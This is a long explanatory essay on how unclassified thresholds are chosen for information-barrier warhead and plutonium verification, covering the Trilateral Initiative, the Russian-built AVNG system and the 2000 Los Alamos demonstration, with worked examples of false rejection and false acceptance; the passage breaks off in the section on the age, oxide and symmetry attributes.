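# Choosing unclassified pass-or-fail thresholds in nuclear warhead verification and in claims about AI

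## Why warhead inspectors are shown only a pass or a fail

Nuclear warhead verification means checking that an object a state declares to be a nuclear warhead, or a component of one, really is one. A treaty that limited warheads, or required states to dismantle them, would depend on such checks. The host owns the object and wants to protect its design secrets. The inspector, who may come from a rival nuclear power, a state without nuclear weapons or an international agency, needs to be convinced that the declaration is true. These aims conflict because a measurement good enough to convince the inspector also contains design information that the host must not reveal. The usual proposal is for a machine to take the measurement in secret, compare it with a number both sides agreed on in advance, and show the inspector only whether the object passed or failed.

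No agreement in force verifies warheads by measuring them. The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited missiles and bombers, which are relatively easy to observe (Perry, 2025, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*), and covered warheads only through counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its Article III, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. For missiles, it counted re-entry vehicles, the heat-resistant cones in which warheads fall back to Earth. Inspectors on a short-notice visit could insist on counting the cones on a missile (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*), but the rule counted each cone as one warhead without requiring proof that it held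 one.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and Russia had stayed out of parts of its verification since 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no legally binding limits on the American or Russian arsenal that month and no active negotiations. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, but made no major breakthrough (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Laboratories have worked on measuring systems for decades, and Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues describe these systems in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) as somewhat mature but not yet used in any treaty. They expect the next stage of arms control to deal with warheads directly. Warheads are much smaller than missiles and harder to follow by satellite,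 so inspectors would have to get closer to the weapon.

### What radiation reveals about a pit

A pit is the fissile core of a nuclear weapon's first stage and usually contains plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues treat the kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in the pit as a warhead's distinguishing feature. Size, weight and the presence of high explosive are not enough to identify a warhead.

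Plutonium has several isotopes, which share the same chemistry but differ in mass. Weapon designers want plutonium-239, which reactors make when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. If the fuel stays in the reactor for long, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 atoms can split on their own, and the neutrons they release can start a bomb's chain reaction too early. Weapons programs therefore take the fuel out soon, so their plutonium has a low ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, called the isotopic ratio. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) describes a weapons-grade test sample with 95.4 percent plutonium-239 and 4.5 percent plutonium-240, a ratio of about 0.047. Plutonium from ordinary power stations' spent fuel typically has a ratio several times higher.

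Both isotopes emit gamma rays, each at its own fixed energies. A detector outside the sealed container sorts the rays by energy into a spectrum, where each isotope produces peaks. Göttsche and Kirchner favor the region around 640 kiloelectronvolts (keV), where a plutonium-240 peak at 642.4 keV lies between plutonium-239 peaks at 640.0 and 645.9 keV. Container walls weaken gamma rays by an amount that depends on their energy, so peaks this close together shrink almost equally and the ratio between them barely changes. Rays in this region also penetrate well. Halving their number takes about 5 millimeters of lead at 600 keV, compared with 0.3 millimeters at 150 keV. Americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages, has a peak at 641.5 keV, so the software has to separate overlapping peaks.

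Gamma rays are a poor guide to the mass of plutonium because the metal absorbs its own radiation. A layer 2.4 millimeters thick halves the rays at 600 keV, so few reach the detector from deep inside. Göttsche and Kirchner describe a Sandia National Laboratories system that estimates a minimum mass from gamma rays alone. It estimated 290 grams for a solid ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239.

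Neutrons escape from the metal far more readily, and plutonium-240 releases about 1,020 of them per second per gram. A bare count does not settle the mass, though. Some of the neutrons come from further fissions that the first neutrons set off, mainly in the plutonium-239, and if the plutonium is an oxide, others come from alpha particles striking oxygen. Neutron multiplicity counting separates these sources. A spontaneous fission releases about two neutrons at once, an induced fission about three, and an alpha reaction one. The counter therefore records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes, which gives three measured rates for three unknowns. Solving the equations yields the mass of plutonium-240, m. With the isotopic ratio r from the gamma rays, and leaving out the rarer isotopes, the total plutonium mass is

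M = m × (1 + 1/r).

Göttsche and Kirchner simulated a 2-kilogram plutonium sphere with 5 percent plutonium-240. Its 100 grams of plutonium-240 emit about 102,000 neutrons a second. The ratio r is 5/95, so 1/r is 19 and the formula gives a total mass of 100 × (1 + 19) = 2,000 grams. In the simulation, a standard storage container raised the count rate by 33 percent, because its filling slowed the neutrons, which made them easier to detect, and scattered some back into the plutonium, where they caused more fissions. An inspector who does not know what lies between the pit and the detector cannot fully correct for this.

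Uranium is harder to measure than plutonium. Even uranium-238 emits about five orders of magnitude fewer neutrons per gram than plutonium-240, and modest shielding stops the main gamma ray of uranium-235. For these reasons, early work on warhead measurement dealt only with plutonium.

### Why the host cannot share the readings

The same radiation also carries information the inspector does not need. Mayhew and colleagues warn that material around the pit absorbs and scatters the rays in a pattern that can in principle reveal the weapon's interior structure. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) lists what a leak might expose, including the ratio of explosive yield to mass and techniques for making weapons small. Such knowledge could help another country build a bomb sooner. It could also let an adversary model the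 host's weapons more precisely, and so weaken the host's confidence in its deterrent.

National law turns these worries into prohibitions. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as Restricted Data. Such data is secret from the moment it exists until the government formally declassifies it. This applies even to a gamma spectrum taken during an inspection. In *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, MacArthur states that any useful radiation measurement of a classified object gives a classified result.

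International law adds a second prohibition when the inspector comes from a country without nuclear weapons. In Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, member nuclear-weapon states promise not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire nuclear weapons. In Article II, member states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek or receive that help. Göttsche and Kirchner infer that the inspector also has an interest in keeping the data hidden, since a careless measurement could put both sides in breach. The promise about assistance does not cover an American inspector in Russia or a Russian inspector in the United States, because both countries are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, so secrecy between them rests on national law and military caution.

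### From the detector to the green light

An information barrier is the equipment and procedures that hide measurement data and release only the agreed result. In the system that MacArthur describes, staff place the sealed container beside a gamma detector and a neutron counter, both of which are inside the barrier. A computer, also inside, calculates the isotopic ratio and the plutonium mass, say 0.05 and 2,000 grams, which are both secret. It then compares each figure with an unclassified threshold that the parties have agreed on. Only the outcome crosses the barrier to the display, where a green light means that the item is consistent with the declaration and a red light means that it is not.

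Each property tested in this way is called an attribute. The host declares that the item has it, and the machine shows only whether it is present or absent. MacArthur's example covers three attributes: the presence of plutonium, an isotopic ratio below a set threshold and a plutonium mass above another. American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts had agreed on the same three in 1998.

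The inspector has some ways to gain confidence in a machine whose workings stay hidden during the test. The design is unclassified, so both parties can study all of it. The machine also has an open mode for measuring unclassified plutonium, in which screens display the full data and the inspector can check whether the lights agree with the readings. MacArthur recommends protecting the host's secrets with several simple layers, so that no single failure releases one, and keeping as little classified data in the system as possible.

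The host and the inspector still worry about different faults in the equipment. In certification, the host checks that it leaks no secrets, for instance through a hidden memory or transmitter. In authentication, the inspector checks that it reports the true result and that the host cannot turn the light green with a concealed switch. Modern electronics make both checks very hard. Kowitt and colleagues note that a chip may hold millions of components about 50 nanometers across, too fine for X-ray imaging to resolve. Some researchers have proposed using 1980s computers instead. Kowitt and colleagues built their circuit from about 500 ordinary analog parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, though they concede that someone could still slip in a doctored part during manufacture or shipping.

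Attributes are one of two main approaches. The other uses a template, a stored measurement of a reference item that both sides accept as a genuine warhead or component. The machine compares each new item with the template and reports a match or a mismatch. Since the machine checks only whether two objects are alike, nobody has to publish a figure for the mass or the isotopic ratio, as the attribute approach requires. A template also distinguishes real items from fakes better, because a lump of plutonium can satisfy a few broad attributes without resembling a real pit. However, the template approach depends on a genuine reference item, which the attribute approach doesn't need. If the host supplies a fake at the start, every later fake of the same kind will match it. Kowitt and colleagues therefore suggest taking the reference item from a deployed weapon chosen at random, reasoning that a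 state is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles.

### Where to put the number

A threshold lets the host avoid declaring the true value, which may be secret. Its usefulness depends on the margin between the threshold and the true value. A threshold close to the true value nearly reveals it, while one far below it lets poor substitutes pass. Göttsche and Kirchner warn that the test then loses its relevance, because it no longer singles out warheads.

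In an invented example, every pit of a certain type contains 3,000 grams of plutonium. This figure is secret, and measurements of the mass scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 150 grams.

With a threshold of 2,900 grams, the inspector learns from a true pass that the pit contains at least that much, and the host would not have agreed to a threshold that its own pits could not reach. The small margin also causes trouble for an honest host, because about one genuine pit in four would measure below 2,900 grams and fail, which is called a false rejection. After enough inspections, anyone who knows the size of the measurement error could also infer from that failure rate that the true mass is about 100 grams above the threshold.

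With a threshold of 300 grams, almost every genuine pit passes and the inspector learns little about its mass. But a cheating host could put 600 grams of weapons-grade plutonium in the container, keep the other 2,400 grams, and still pass about 98 times in 100. A non-genuine item that passes is called a false acceptance. The plutonium from one real pit would supply five such fakes, and the host could claim credit for five dismantled warheads. A better detector would reduce false rejections with a threshold of 2,900 grams, but with a threshold of 300 grams even a perfect detector would pass the fake every time, because the fake contains more than 300 grams.

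A threshold of 2,500 grams looks like a sensible compromise. Fewer than one genuine pit in 2,000 would fail, and a cheat would have to put most of a pit's worth of plutonium into each fake. But using this threshold would make public that this type of pit contains more than 2.5 kilograms. Whether the host can accept that disclosure depends on what outsiders already know and on how much the new bound narrows their estimates, which one can measure in bits. The isotopic ratio poses the same problem in reverse, since its threshold is a ceiling and the danger is setting it too close above the true value.

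Göttsche and Kirchner would like measurements that depend less on shielding and geometry, so that thresholds could be set closer to the real values and inspectors could gain more confidence. Such measurements would remove a technical reason for wide margins, but the host would still have its own reason to want wide margins. They also note that governments have published little about why they chose particular attributes.

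## The Trilateral Initiative and its plutonium mass threshold, 1996–2009

The Trilateral Initiative was an effort by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, to design inspections around thresholds of this kind. It ran from 1996 to 2002. Nicholas (2023), in *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*, dates its launch to a meeting in Vienna on September 17, 1996, between Russia's atomic energy minister, the American energy secretary and the IAEA's director general. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference abstract, counts 98 three-way events over six years.

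The United States and Russia had both declared some of their weapons plutonium surplus, and the Initiative aimed to put such material under permanent IAEA monitoring. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the Initiative, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* why existing arrangements were inadequate. In 1993 the United States had placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under voluntary IAEA inspection, but it could withdraw the material at any time. Transfers under the Initiative would be irreversible and could include items that were still secret, such as whole pits. A country could instead process its pits first and hand over plutonium with no secret properties, but that takes a long time. In a chapter of *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR,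 Shea estimates that accepting weapon components as they are could speed up progress by more than ten years.

### Hidden results and public reference values

In its ordinary inspections, the IAEA may measure plutonium as accurately as laboratories allow. The Initiative's working group first looked for an instrument that inspectors could use just as freely because it could not detect classified information, but according to Shea, the group found none. The American technical team, whose members came from four national laboratories, believed that all standard nondestructive methods would reveal classified information, according to *Instrument Recommendations for Trilateral Initiative Attribute Verification Measurement Technologies* (Nicholas, Johnson and colleagues, 1998). The two governments also could not simply trust the IAEA with the readings because, Shea argues, their promise under the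 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire nuclear weapons logically extends to an international agency.

The parties therefore agreed on an information barrier and unclassified reference values, but they still had to decide which comparisons to make. At a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in December 1997, experts from all three parties outlined four increasingly specific claims that a host might make, which Nicholas and colleagues reproduce in their 1998 report. The first was a number of containers, which inspectors could check by counting the containers, reading their bar codes and noting their type. The second was a number of containers with plutonium, for which inspectors would also need evidence from gamma rays, neutrons or heat. The third specified that the plutonium was of weapon origin, and the fourth that there were more than X grams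 of it in each container.

Each stronger claim rules out an easy way to cheat. Empty containers would pass a bare count. A few grams of plutonium from a power station's spent fuel would pass a check for plutonium, and a few grams of weapons plutonium would pass a check for that. Only the strongest claim covers quantity, and only that claim needs a public number for the mass of a secret object. The experts gave no value for X. They also left blank the columns for the results the IAEA would see and the conclusions it could draw.

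The three parties met again at Obninsk, in Russia, on March 10–13, 1998, and agreed to develop methods for testing the same three attributes as MacArthur's system. The experts now wrote of "weapon-grade" plutonium instead of "weapon-origin" plutonium. The difference matters because detectors can measure plutonium's isotopic composition, but composition alone does not establish that it was ever in a weapon.

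### A mass threshold for each facility

By late 2001 the parties had agreed on a maximum isotopic ratio of 0.1, a limit that both countries' weapons plutonium meets. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), a team that included specialists from all three parties, report in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* that the mass threshold had not yet been defined and would most likely be "inventory specific." Shea likewise describes an agreed minimum for each facility.

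Neither account explains this choice, but a likely reason is that the amount of plutonium differs from one warhead model to another, as Shea points out in the UNIDIR chapter. A single threshold for every store would have to lie below the lightest genuine item in any of them. In an invented example, the pits in one store contain 2.6 to 3 kilograms of plutonium and those in another contain 4.2 to 4.5 kilograms. A common threshold could be no higher than about 2.4 kilograms, so a cheat at the second store could hold back more than 40 percent of the plutonium in every container. A separate threshold of 4 kilograms for that store would prevent most of this.

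However, a separate threshold for one store would also disclose more. A common figure of 2.4 kilograms applies to a mixture of weapons, while a figure of 4 kilograms for one store applies only to the models held there. An outsider who knew which models those were would have a close lower bound on the plutonium in each. The parties also had no fixed inventory to work from. Mayhew notes in *Verification Is Possible* that the Initiative had no concrete goals for how much material either country would submit.

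### Why the Initiative ended

According to Shea, Russia and the United States were about to agree on a model verification agreement in November 2001. The Initiative then lost political support. The George W. Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had adopted in 2000, which endorsed the Initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less supportive than its predecessor. A separate agreement in 2000, in which each country promised to turn 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, had already drawn attention away from the Initiative. A different American team negotiated that agreement, and the IAEA heard of it only when the talks were nearly over.

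In September 2002 the three parties declared the Initiative a success and closed it, leaving each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, which neither did. In its final report, the working group found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such inspections. Mayhew agrees that political will was the main thing missing, but lists three unsettled matters: how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay (one unofficial estimate was 10 million dollars a year), and what would make a transfer irreversible. Mayhew thinks it likely that more time would have resolved all three. At a seminar summarized in the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), held that same year, Shea and the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood regarded the closure as a lost opportunity.

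### The Russian-built machine

The American and Russian laboratories carried on without the IAEA. On November 30, 2001, they had signed a contract in Vienna for a measuring system called AVNG, for attribute verification by neutron and gamma-ray measurement. All three parties had worked on the initial design (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). The United States paid for the system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in the closed city of Sarov, built it. It was intended for inspectors to use at the storage facility for weapons material at Mayak, in the Urals.

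Building AVNG in Russia avoided a problem the Initiative had faced from the start. Russian participants had warned that their security officials would have to examine any equipment the IAEA brought in, which could take 18 months for each piece. If they rejected a piece, they would not say why and would probably keep it. If they approved it, the IAEA could not open it again without voiding the approval, and so could not rule out tampering. Under the compromise Shea describes in the UNIDIR chapter, all three parties would design the equipment together and watch its manufacture, and the IAEA and the host would each test parts chosen at random. Since the IAEA had left before AVNG was complete, it would still have to authenticate the machine before using it.

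AVNG fills a shielded room. A sealed container goes into a neutron counter with 164 detector tubes, next to a germanium detector for gamma rays. Three pairs of red and green lamps outside the room show the results, and in secure mode inspectors see nothing else. The open mode, used for unclassified plutonium, works as it does in MacArthur's system. The operator cannot choose the mode. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, describes optical sensors that detect two grooves around the container, which mark its contents as unclassified. Without the grooves, the machine stays in secure mode. It does not measure an item until it has completed a calibration and a background measurement.

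The 2001 design included a "security watchdog," a separate device that controlled the power supply. To protect the host, the watchdog would cut the power if someone broke into the system in secure mode, erasing the measurement data because the memory could not hold them without electricity. The watchdog also had no data connection to the measuring equipment, which helped the inspector. Langner and colleagues reason that the equipment would behave the same way in both modes because it had no information about whether an item was secret. With that information, a dishonest host could program it to report truthfully only when the inspector could see the full data. The finished machine relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems had, according to Smith and MacArthur, which gives an inspector more code to check.

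### Four test sources and a three-day demonstration

To test the thresholds, the builders needed plutonium with unclassified properties. Technicians at Mayak made four plutonium oxide sources from spent power-reactor fuel, and Russian institutes certified their mass and isotopic ratio. The table lists the certified values reported by Livke, Hauck and colleagues in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, along with the result each source should produce.

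| Plutonium mass (kg) | Isotopic ratio | Ratio below 0.1? | Mass above 2 kg? | Use in the 2009 demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.994 | 0.072 | Yes | No | Twice in open mode |
| 3.477 | 0.072 | Yes | Yes | Once in open mode |
| 0.999 | 0.254 | No | No | Twice in open mode, once in secure mode |
| 2.006 | 0.107 | No | Yes | None listed |

The three-day demonstration took place in Sarov in June 2009. The American visitors could not enter the secure area, so they followed events by telephone from a conference room and watched a video of each morning's work in the afternoon. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how the visitors checked that the video was genuine. Each day they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. They also asked the staff by telephone to smile and wave at the camera.

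The correct lights came on for every measurement. The staff also measured a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. On the last day they measured the source with a ratio of 0.254 in open mode, filled in the grooves on its container, and measured it again in secure mode as if it were secret. They then opened the electronics room during secure operation, opened the neutron counter in the middle of a run, pressed the emergency stop and cut the main power. The computers shut down as designed.

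The sources that the staff measured were easy cases for the mass threshold, because they contained either about half of 2 kilograms or about one and three-quarter times as much. A harder case was the source at 2.006 kilograms, only 6 grams above the threshold, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it during the three days. *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* (Livke, Bulatov and colleagues, 2010) reports that when another Russian institute checked the sources with its own neutron counters, the mass it obtained for this one differed from the certified value by 4.5 percent, partly because of the oxide's extra neutrons. That is about 90 grams, so an error of that size could have produced either a pass or a fail. *Testing the AVNG* (2010) reports that the builders had tested the thresholds in both modes before the visit, but the only secure-mode measurement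 that the Americans saw was of an item that should fail on both ratio and mass.

### Why 2 kilograms?

No known publication explains why the threshold was set at 2 kilograms. *Progress of the AVNG System* (2005) still refers only to "an agreed to threshold value" for mass. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, 2010) gives the 2-kilogram figure without explaining it, as do the other papers by the system's builders.

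In a 2004 letter, Alexander Rumyantsev, then head of Russia's atomic energy agency, disclosed that some containers at Mayak would hold at most 4 kilograms of plutonium and others at most 5.6 kilograms, depending on the metal's crystal form (Digges 2004). A threshold of 2 kilograms is half of the smaller limit and four times the 500 grams that American scientists had used in a demonstration in 2000. It is also a quarter of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains as roughly the amount from which a first bomb might be possible, allowing for losses in manufacture.

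None of this shows why the builders chose 2 kilograms, and it would be unwise to read the number as a lower bound on the plutonium mass of Russian pits. The demonstration used only unclassified plutonium. The builders may have picked a round figure that fell between the masses of their test sources, leaving the value for real inspections to be negotiated later.

### How much plutonium a pass would confirm

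The cost of a low threshold grows with the size of the store. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 containers should each hold 4 kilograms, which makes 4 tonnes in all. If every container passes a perfectly accurate test at 2 kilograms, the inspector can be sure of 2 tonnes. Up to 2 more tonnes remain unconfirmed. With a threshold of 0.5 kilograms, the inspector can be sure of only half a tonne, and up to 3.5 tonnes remain unconfirmed. In general,

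unconfirmed mass = number of containers × (expected mass − threshold).

The plutonium may all be there, but the test cannot distinguish a full store from one in which every container barely passes.

The working group treated a loss of about 1 percent of the monitored inventory as a possible strategic change, although it never formally adopted the figure and used it mainly to decide how many containers to check. In the example, 1 percent is 40 kilograms, and the unconfirmed amount at a 2-kilogram threshold is 50 times larger. To reduce that amount to 40 kilograms, the parties would need a threshold of 3.96 kilograms. This would practically reveal the true mass, so no threshold could have both met the 1 percent standard for plutonium mass and kept that mass secret. The 3.96-kilogram threshold would also fail about one genuine container in six, even if the measurement error had a standard deviation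 of only 1 percent.

The amounts would be larger at Mayak. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) puts the plutonium in pits stored there at 25 tonnes. If every container held the 4-kilogram maximum, there would be 6,250 containers, and passing them all at the 2-kilogram threshold would confirm 12.5 tonnes. If each held 5.6 kilograms, there would be about 4,460, and passing them all would confirm about 9 tonnes.

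The IAEA could not have calculated the gap, because the host would not have declared the mass in each container. It could conclude from a pass that the container held plutonium with an isotopic ratio below 0.1 and a mass above the threshold, but not that the plutonium came from a weapon. The 3.5-kilogram source at Sarov, whose plutonium came from power-reactor fuel, turned all three lights green.

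The parties had accepted this limit early on. Shea describes four levels of ambition they considered, from taking only unclassified material to tracking warheads from the moment they leave their missiles. They chose to accept classified items without trying to confirm that they were warheads or warhead parts. Under that approach, a lump of weapons-grade plutonium is nearly as good as a pit, since either way the material is no longer available for weapons. The main risk is then that a host gets credit for more plutonium than it hands over. An agency could avoid that by crediting each container with only the threshold mass, but an honest host would then get credit for only part of what it had given up.

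Shea's UNIDIR chapter suggests that the machine could later place each item in a mass range, such as 1 to 2 kilograms, instead of testing it against a single threshold. If all 1,000 containers in the example fell between 3 and 4 kilograms, the total would be known to lie between 3 and 4 tonnes. But the host would also disclose an upper limit on each item's mass, which a pass against a single threshold does not reveal.

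The attribute test was also meant to be only the first step. Under the plan that VCDNP summarizes, inspectors would seal and monitor the containers and check them again on arrival at a conversion plant. The plant would process the plutonium out of their sight into a form with no secret properties, and the IAEA would then measure it by its normal methods to get an exact total. This could undo some of the earlier secrecy, because dividing the total by the number of containers would give the average mass, unless the host had blended in other plutonium.

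In ordinary IAEA inspections, a failed test triggers closer measurements. Under the Initiative, the IAEA could only have refused to take the container into monitored storage. It would have had no way to find out whether the host had tried to cheat, the detector had given a wrong reading, or a genuine item had fallen just short of the threshold.

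## The Los Alamos demonstration of 2000 and its six thresholds

The builders of AVNG did not explain their 2-kilogram threshold, but an American team had already published reasons for most of the thresholds in an earlier machine. The team showed this machine to Russian officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory, New Mexico, in August 2000, at the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration. The machine used a neutron counter and two germanium gamma detectors, all behind an information barrier, to test items, including a real American pit, for six attributes.

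The project grew out of American support for the storage facility at Mayak. Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium stored there would come from dismantled weapons, but Russia treated the plutonium's isotopic composition and mass as secret, as Avens, Doyle and Mullen explain in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* (2001). The demonstration was not part of the Trilateral Initiative, but the same American and Russian specialists took part in both, according to Langner, Landry and colleagues in *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States* (2001).

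### Four tests for an attribute

In *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, Johnson (2000) sets out four tests for a useful attribute. It should be relevant, helping to separate the items an agreement covers from those it excludes, even if imperfectly. It should be measurable in a reasonable time with realistic equipment. It should be negotiable, because a host can hardly discuss a property with a foreign government if it keeps the property's existence secret. It should be limited, so that the measurement collects as little sensitive information as possible.

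Johnson, who worked at Los Alamos, then lists what is generally true of a plutonium weapon component. The plutonium is weapons-grade, there is a relatively large amount of it, it is metal rather than oxide, it has a fixed shape, and it is old. Which properties matter depends on what the inspector needs to tell apart. Johnson's example is a planned American plant that would take pits apart and convert their plutonium. The plant's output would still be weapons-grade, plentiful and old, and might still be metal, so only its shape would distinguish it from an intact component.

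Gallium looked like a promising attribute. Weapon makers add it to plutonium to keep the metal in a stable crystal form, and since this is public knowledge, the two sides could have negotiated about it. The team hoped that alpha particles or neutrons from the plutonium would cause the gallium to emit gamma rays. They tested unclassified pieces of plutonium that they knew contained gallium, but the machine's detectors picked up no clear sign of it, so the team dropped the attribute.

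Similarly, no radiation measurement can directly prove that plutonium of unknown shape is metal. A detector can look for signs of oxide, so the team tested for the absence of oxide instead. This is a weaker claim because the plutonium could be in some other compound.

Johnson applies much the same tests to thresholds as to attributes. The table shows the six thresholds that Johnson lists in *Sources and Thresholds for the United States Demonstration*. All were unclassified, and the team chose them for this demonstration only.

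| Attribute | What an item needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Characteristic gamma peaks at least 5 standard deviations above background |
| Isotopic ratio | Below 0.1 |
| Plutonium mass | Above 500 grams |
| Age | Last separated from americium before January 1, 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | At most one of two signs of oxide: many extra neutrons, or a gamma peak at 871 keV |
| Symmetry | Neutron counts within 15 percent of the average in all eight banks of detectors |

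The threshold for the presence of plutonium came from simple statistics. A gamma detector always records some stray counts at the energies where plutonium has its peaks, and their number varies by chance. If the detector normally records 10,000 stray counts at one of these energies, the standard deviation is about 100, so a peak would need at least 500 extra counts, or five standard deviations. Chance alone would produce that many only about once in 3.5 million measurements. This threshold reveals nothing new about the item, since the host has already declared that it contains plutonium.

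### An isotopic ratio of 0.1

The team set the isotopic threshold at a plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio of 0.1, without basing it on the American or Russian definition of weapons-grade plutonium. Russia regarded its definition as sensitive, and Johnson explains that citing it in the machine might have made Russia less willing to accept the technology. The American definition is public and requires less than 7 percent plutonium-240, or a ratio of about 0.075. Leaving out the rarer isotopes, a ratio of 0.1 means about 9 percent plutonium-240, so plutonium with 8 percent would pass even though it falls outside the American definition.

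*Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) describes an American weapons-grade item with 93.5 percent plutonium-239 and 6.0 percent plutonium-240, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.064. Johnson gives a ratio of about 0.25 for reactor-grade plutonium. The threshold of 0.1 lies between these ratios, well away from both.

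These margins mattered because the measurement was rough. Plutonium emits few of the gamma rays that the machine used for the ratio. Johnson expected an error of perhaps 10 percent in the ratio and noted that reducing it to 1 percent would take prohibitively long. If the error comes mainly from chance variation in the counts, it shrinks with the square root of the measuring time, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as long. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, reports that the machine needed about an hour for all six attributes, so at 1 percent accuracy it might have needed four days for each item.

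One of the test sources came closer to the threshold. It consisted of plates of a plutonium-aluminum alloy, made years earlier as fuel for an experimental reactor, with about 12 percent plutonium-240. If the rest is plutonium-239, their ratio is 12/88, or 0.136. They should fail, but Johnson expected them to pass about 2 percent of the time because of chance variation in the counts. With normally distributed errors, that happens when the threshold lies 2.05 standard deviations below the true ratio. The standard deviation is then

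(0.136 − 0.1) / 2.05 = 0.018,

or about 13 percent of the true ratio. This is somewhat worse than Johnson's general figure of 10 percent, perhaps because the plates contained little plutonium and so emitted fewer gamma rays.

The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold, with a 13 percent error applied to both the weapons-grade item and the plates.

| Threshold | Weapons-grade item fails (false rejection) | Plates pass (false acceptance) |
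|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 24% | 0.01% |
| 0.08 | 3% | 0.07% |
| 0.09 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.001% | 2% |
| 0.12 | less than 0.001% | 18% |

On these figures, a threshold of 0.09 would have kept both errors below half a percent. At 0.1, an honest host would almost never have an item rejected, but the plates would occasionally pass. At 0.075, the American definition, roughly one in ten of an honest host's weapons-grade items would fail. Reactor-grade plutonium would almost never pass at any threshold in the table except 0.2, where about 6 percent of items would. Johnson leaves open which error a treaty should tolerate more, since that depends on politics and on how a facility operates.

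Repeating a measurement shifts this balance. Whiteson and MacArthur (1999), in *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, asked for a procedure for measuring an item again after an error. This would help an honest host whose item failed by bad luck, but it would also give a cheat more chances to pass. Plates with a 2 percent chance of passing each measurement would have about an 18 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The parties would therefore have to agree on the number of attempts as well as the threshold.

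### A mass of 500 grams

The team took the mass threshold from a statement the American government had already declassified, that every American pit containing plutonium contains at least 500 grams of it. Officials could not elaborate on the statement. Kouzes and Geelhood (2000), in *Methods for Attribute Measurement and Alternatives to Multiplicity Counting*, also call 500 grams the unclassified threshold for material of weapon origin. The team could therefore publish a threshold without asking anyone to declassify a new one. The Russian visitors learned from a pass only what was already public about every American plutonium pit.

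Göttsche and Kirchner suggest that the threshold may also have been set so low to let genuine warheads pass even when undeclared shielding makes their measured mass smaller than their true mass. That may have been an added benefit, but the earlier declassification explains why the team chose exactly 500 grams.

The Nagasaki bomb, the one early bomb whose plutonium mass is public, contained about 6 kilograms, 12 times the threshold. Modern pits may contain less, and the threshold, like any common threshold, had to be low enough for the lightest design to pass.

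A pit had to contain more than 500 grams to pass the 500-gram threshold reliably, because the mass measurement was imprecise. The draft requirements that Kouzes and Geelhood reproduce call for a measured mass within 10 percent of the true mass nine times out of ten, which means a standard deviation of about 6 percent if errors are normally distributed. A pit with exactly 500 grams would satisfy the declassified statement but fail the test half the time. To fail only about once in 700 measurements, a pit would need about 610 grams. The team presumably knew that its pit contained well over 500 grams, and an outsider could infer this from the choice of threshold.

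A low threshold also allows the instrument to be simpler. Kouzes and Geelhood considered neutron counters that record pairs of neutrons but not threes, and therefore cannot correct for the extra fissions that neutrons set off inside the plutonium. In a piece of about 500 grams, these fissions raise the total neutron count by only about 5 percent but can raise the number of pairs by 28 percent, so a cheat could pass a 500-gram threshold with about 390 grams. In a 4-kilogram piece, the fissions can increase the number of pairs tenfold, but the error would not change the result because the true mass is far above 500 grams.

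### Age, oxide and symmetry

The age threshold also has a political origin. Under an agreement on plutonium production reactors, the United States and Russia had set aside the plutonium they produced from the beginning of 1997, so that it could not be used in weapons. A weapon component should therefore contain only older plutonium.

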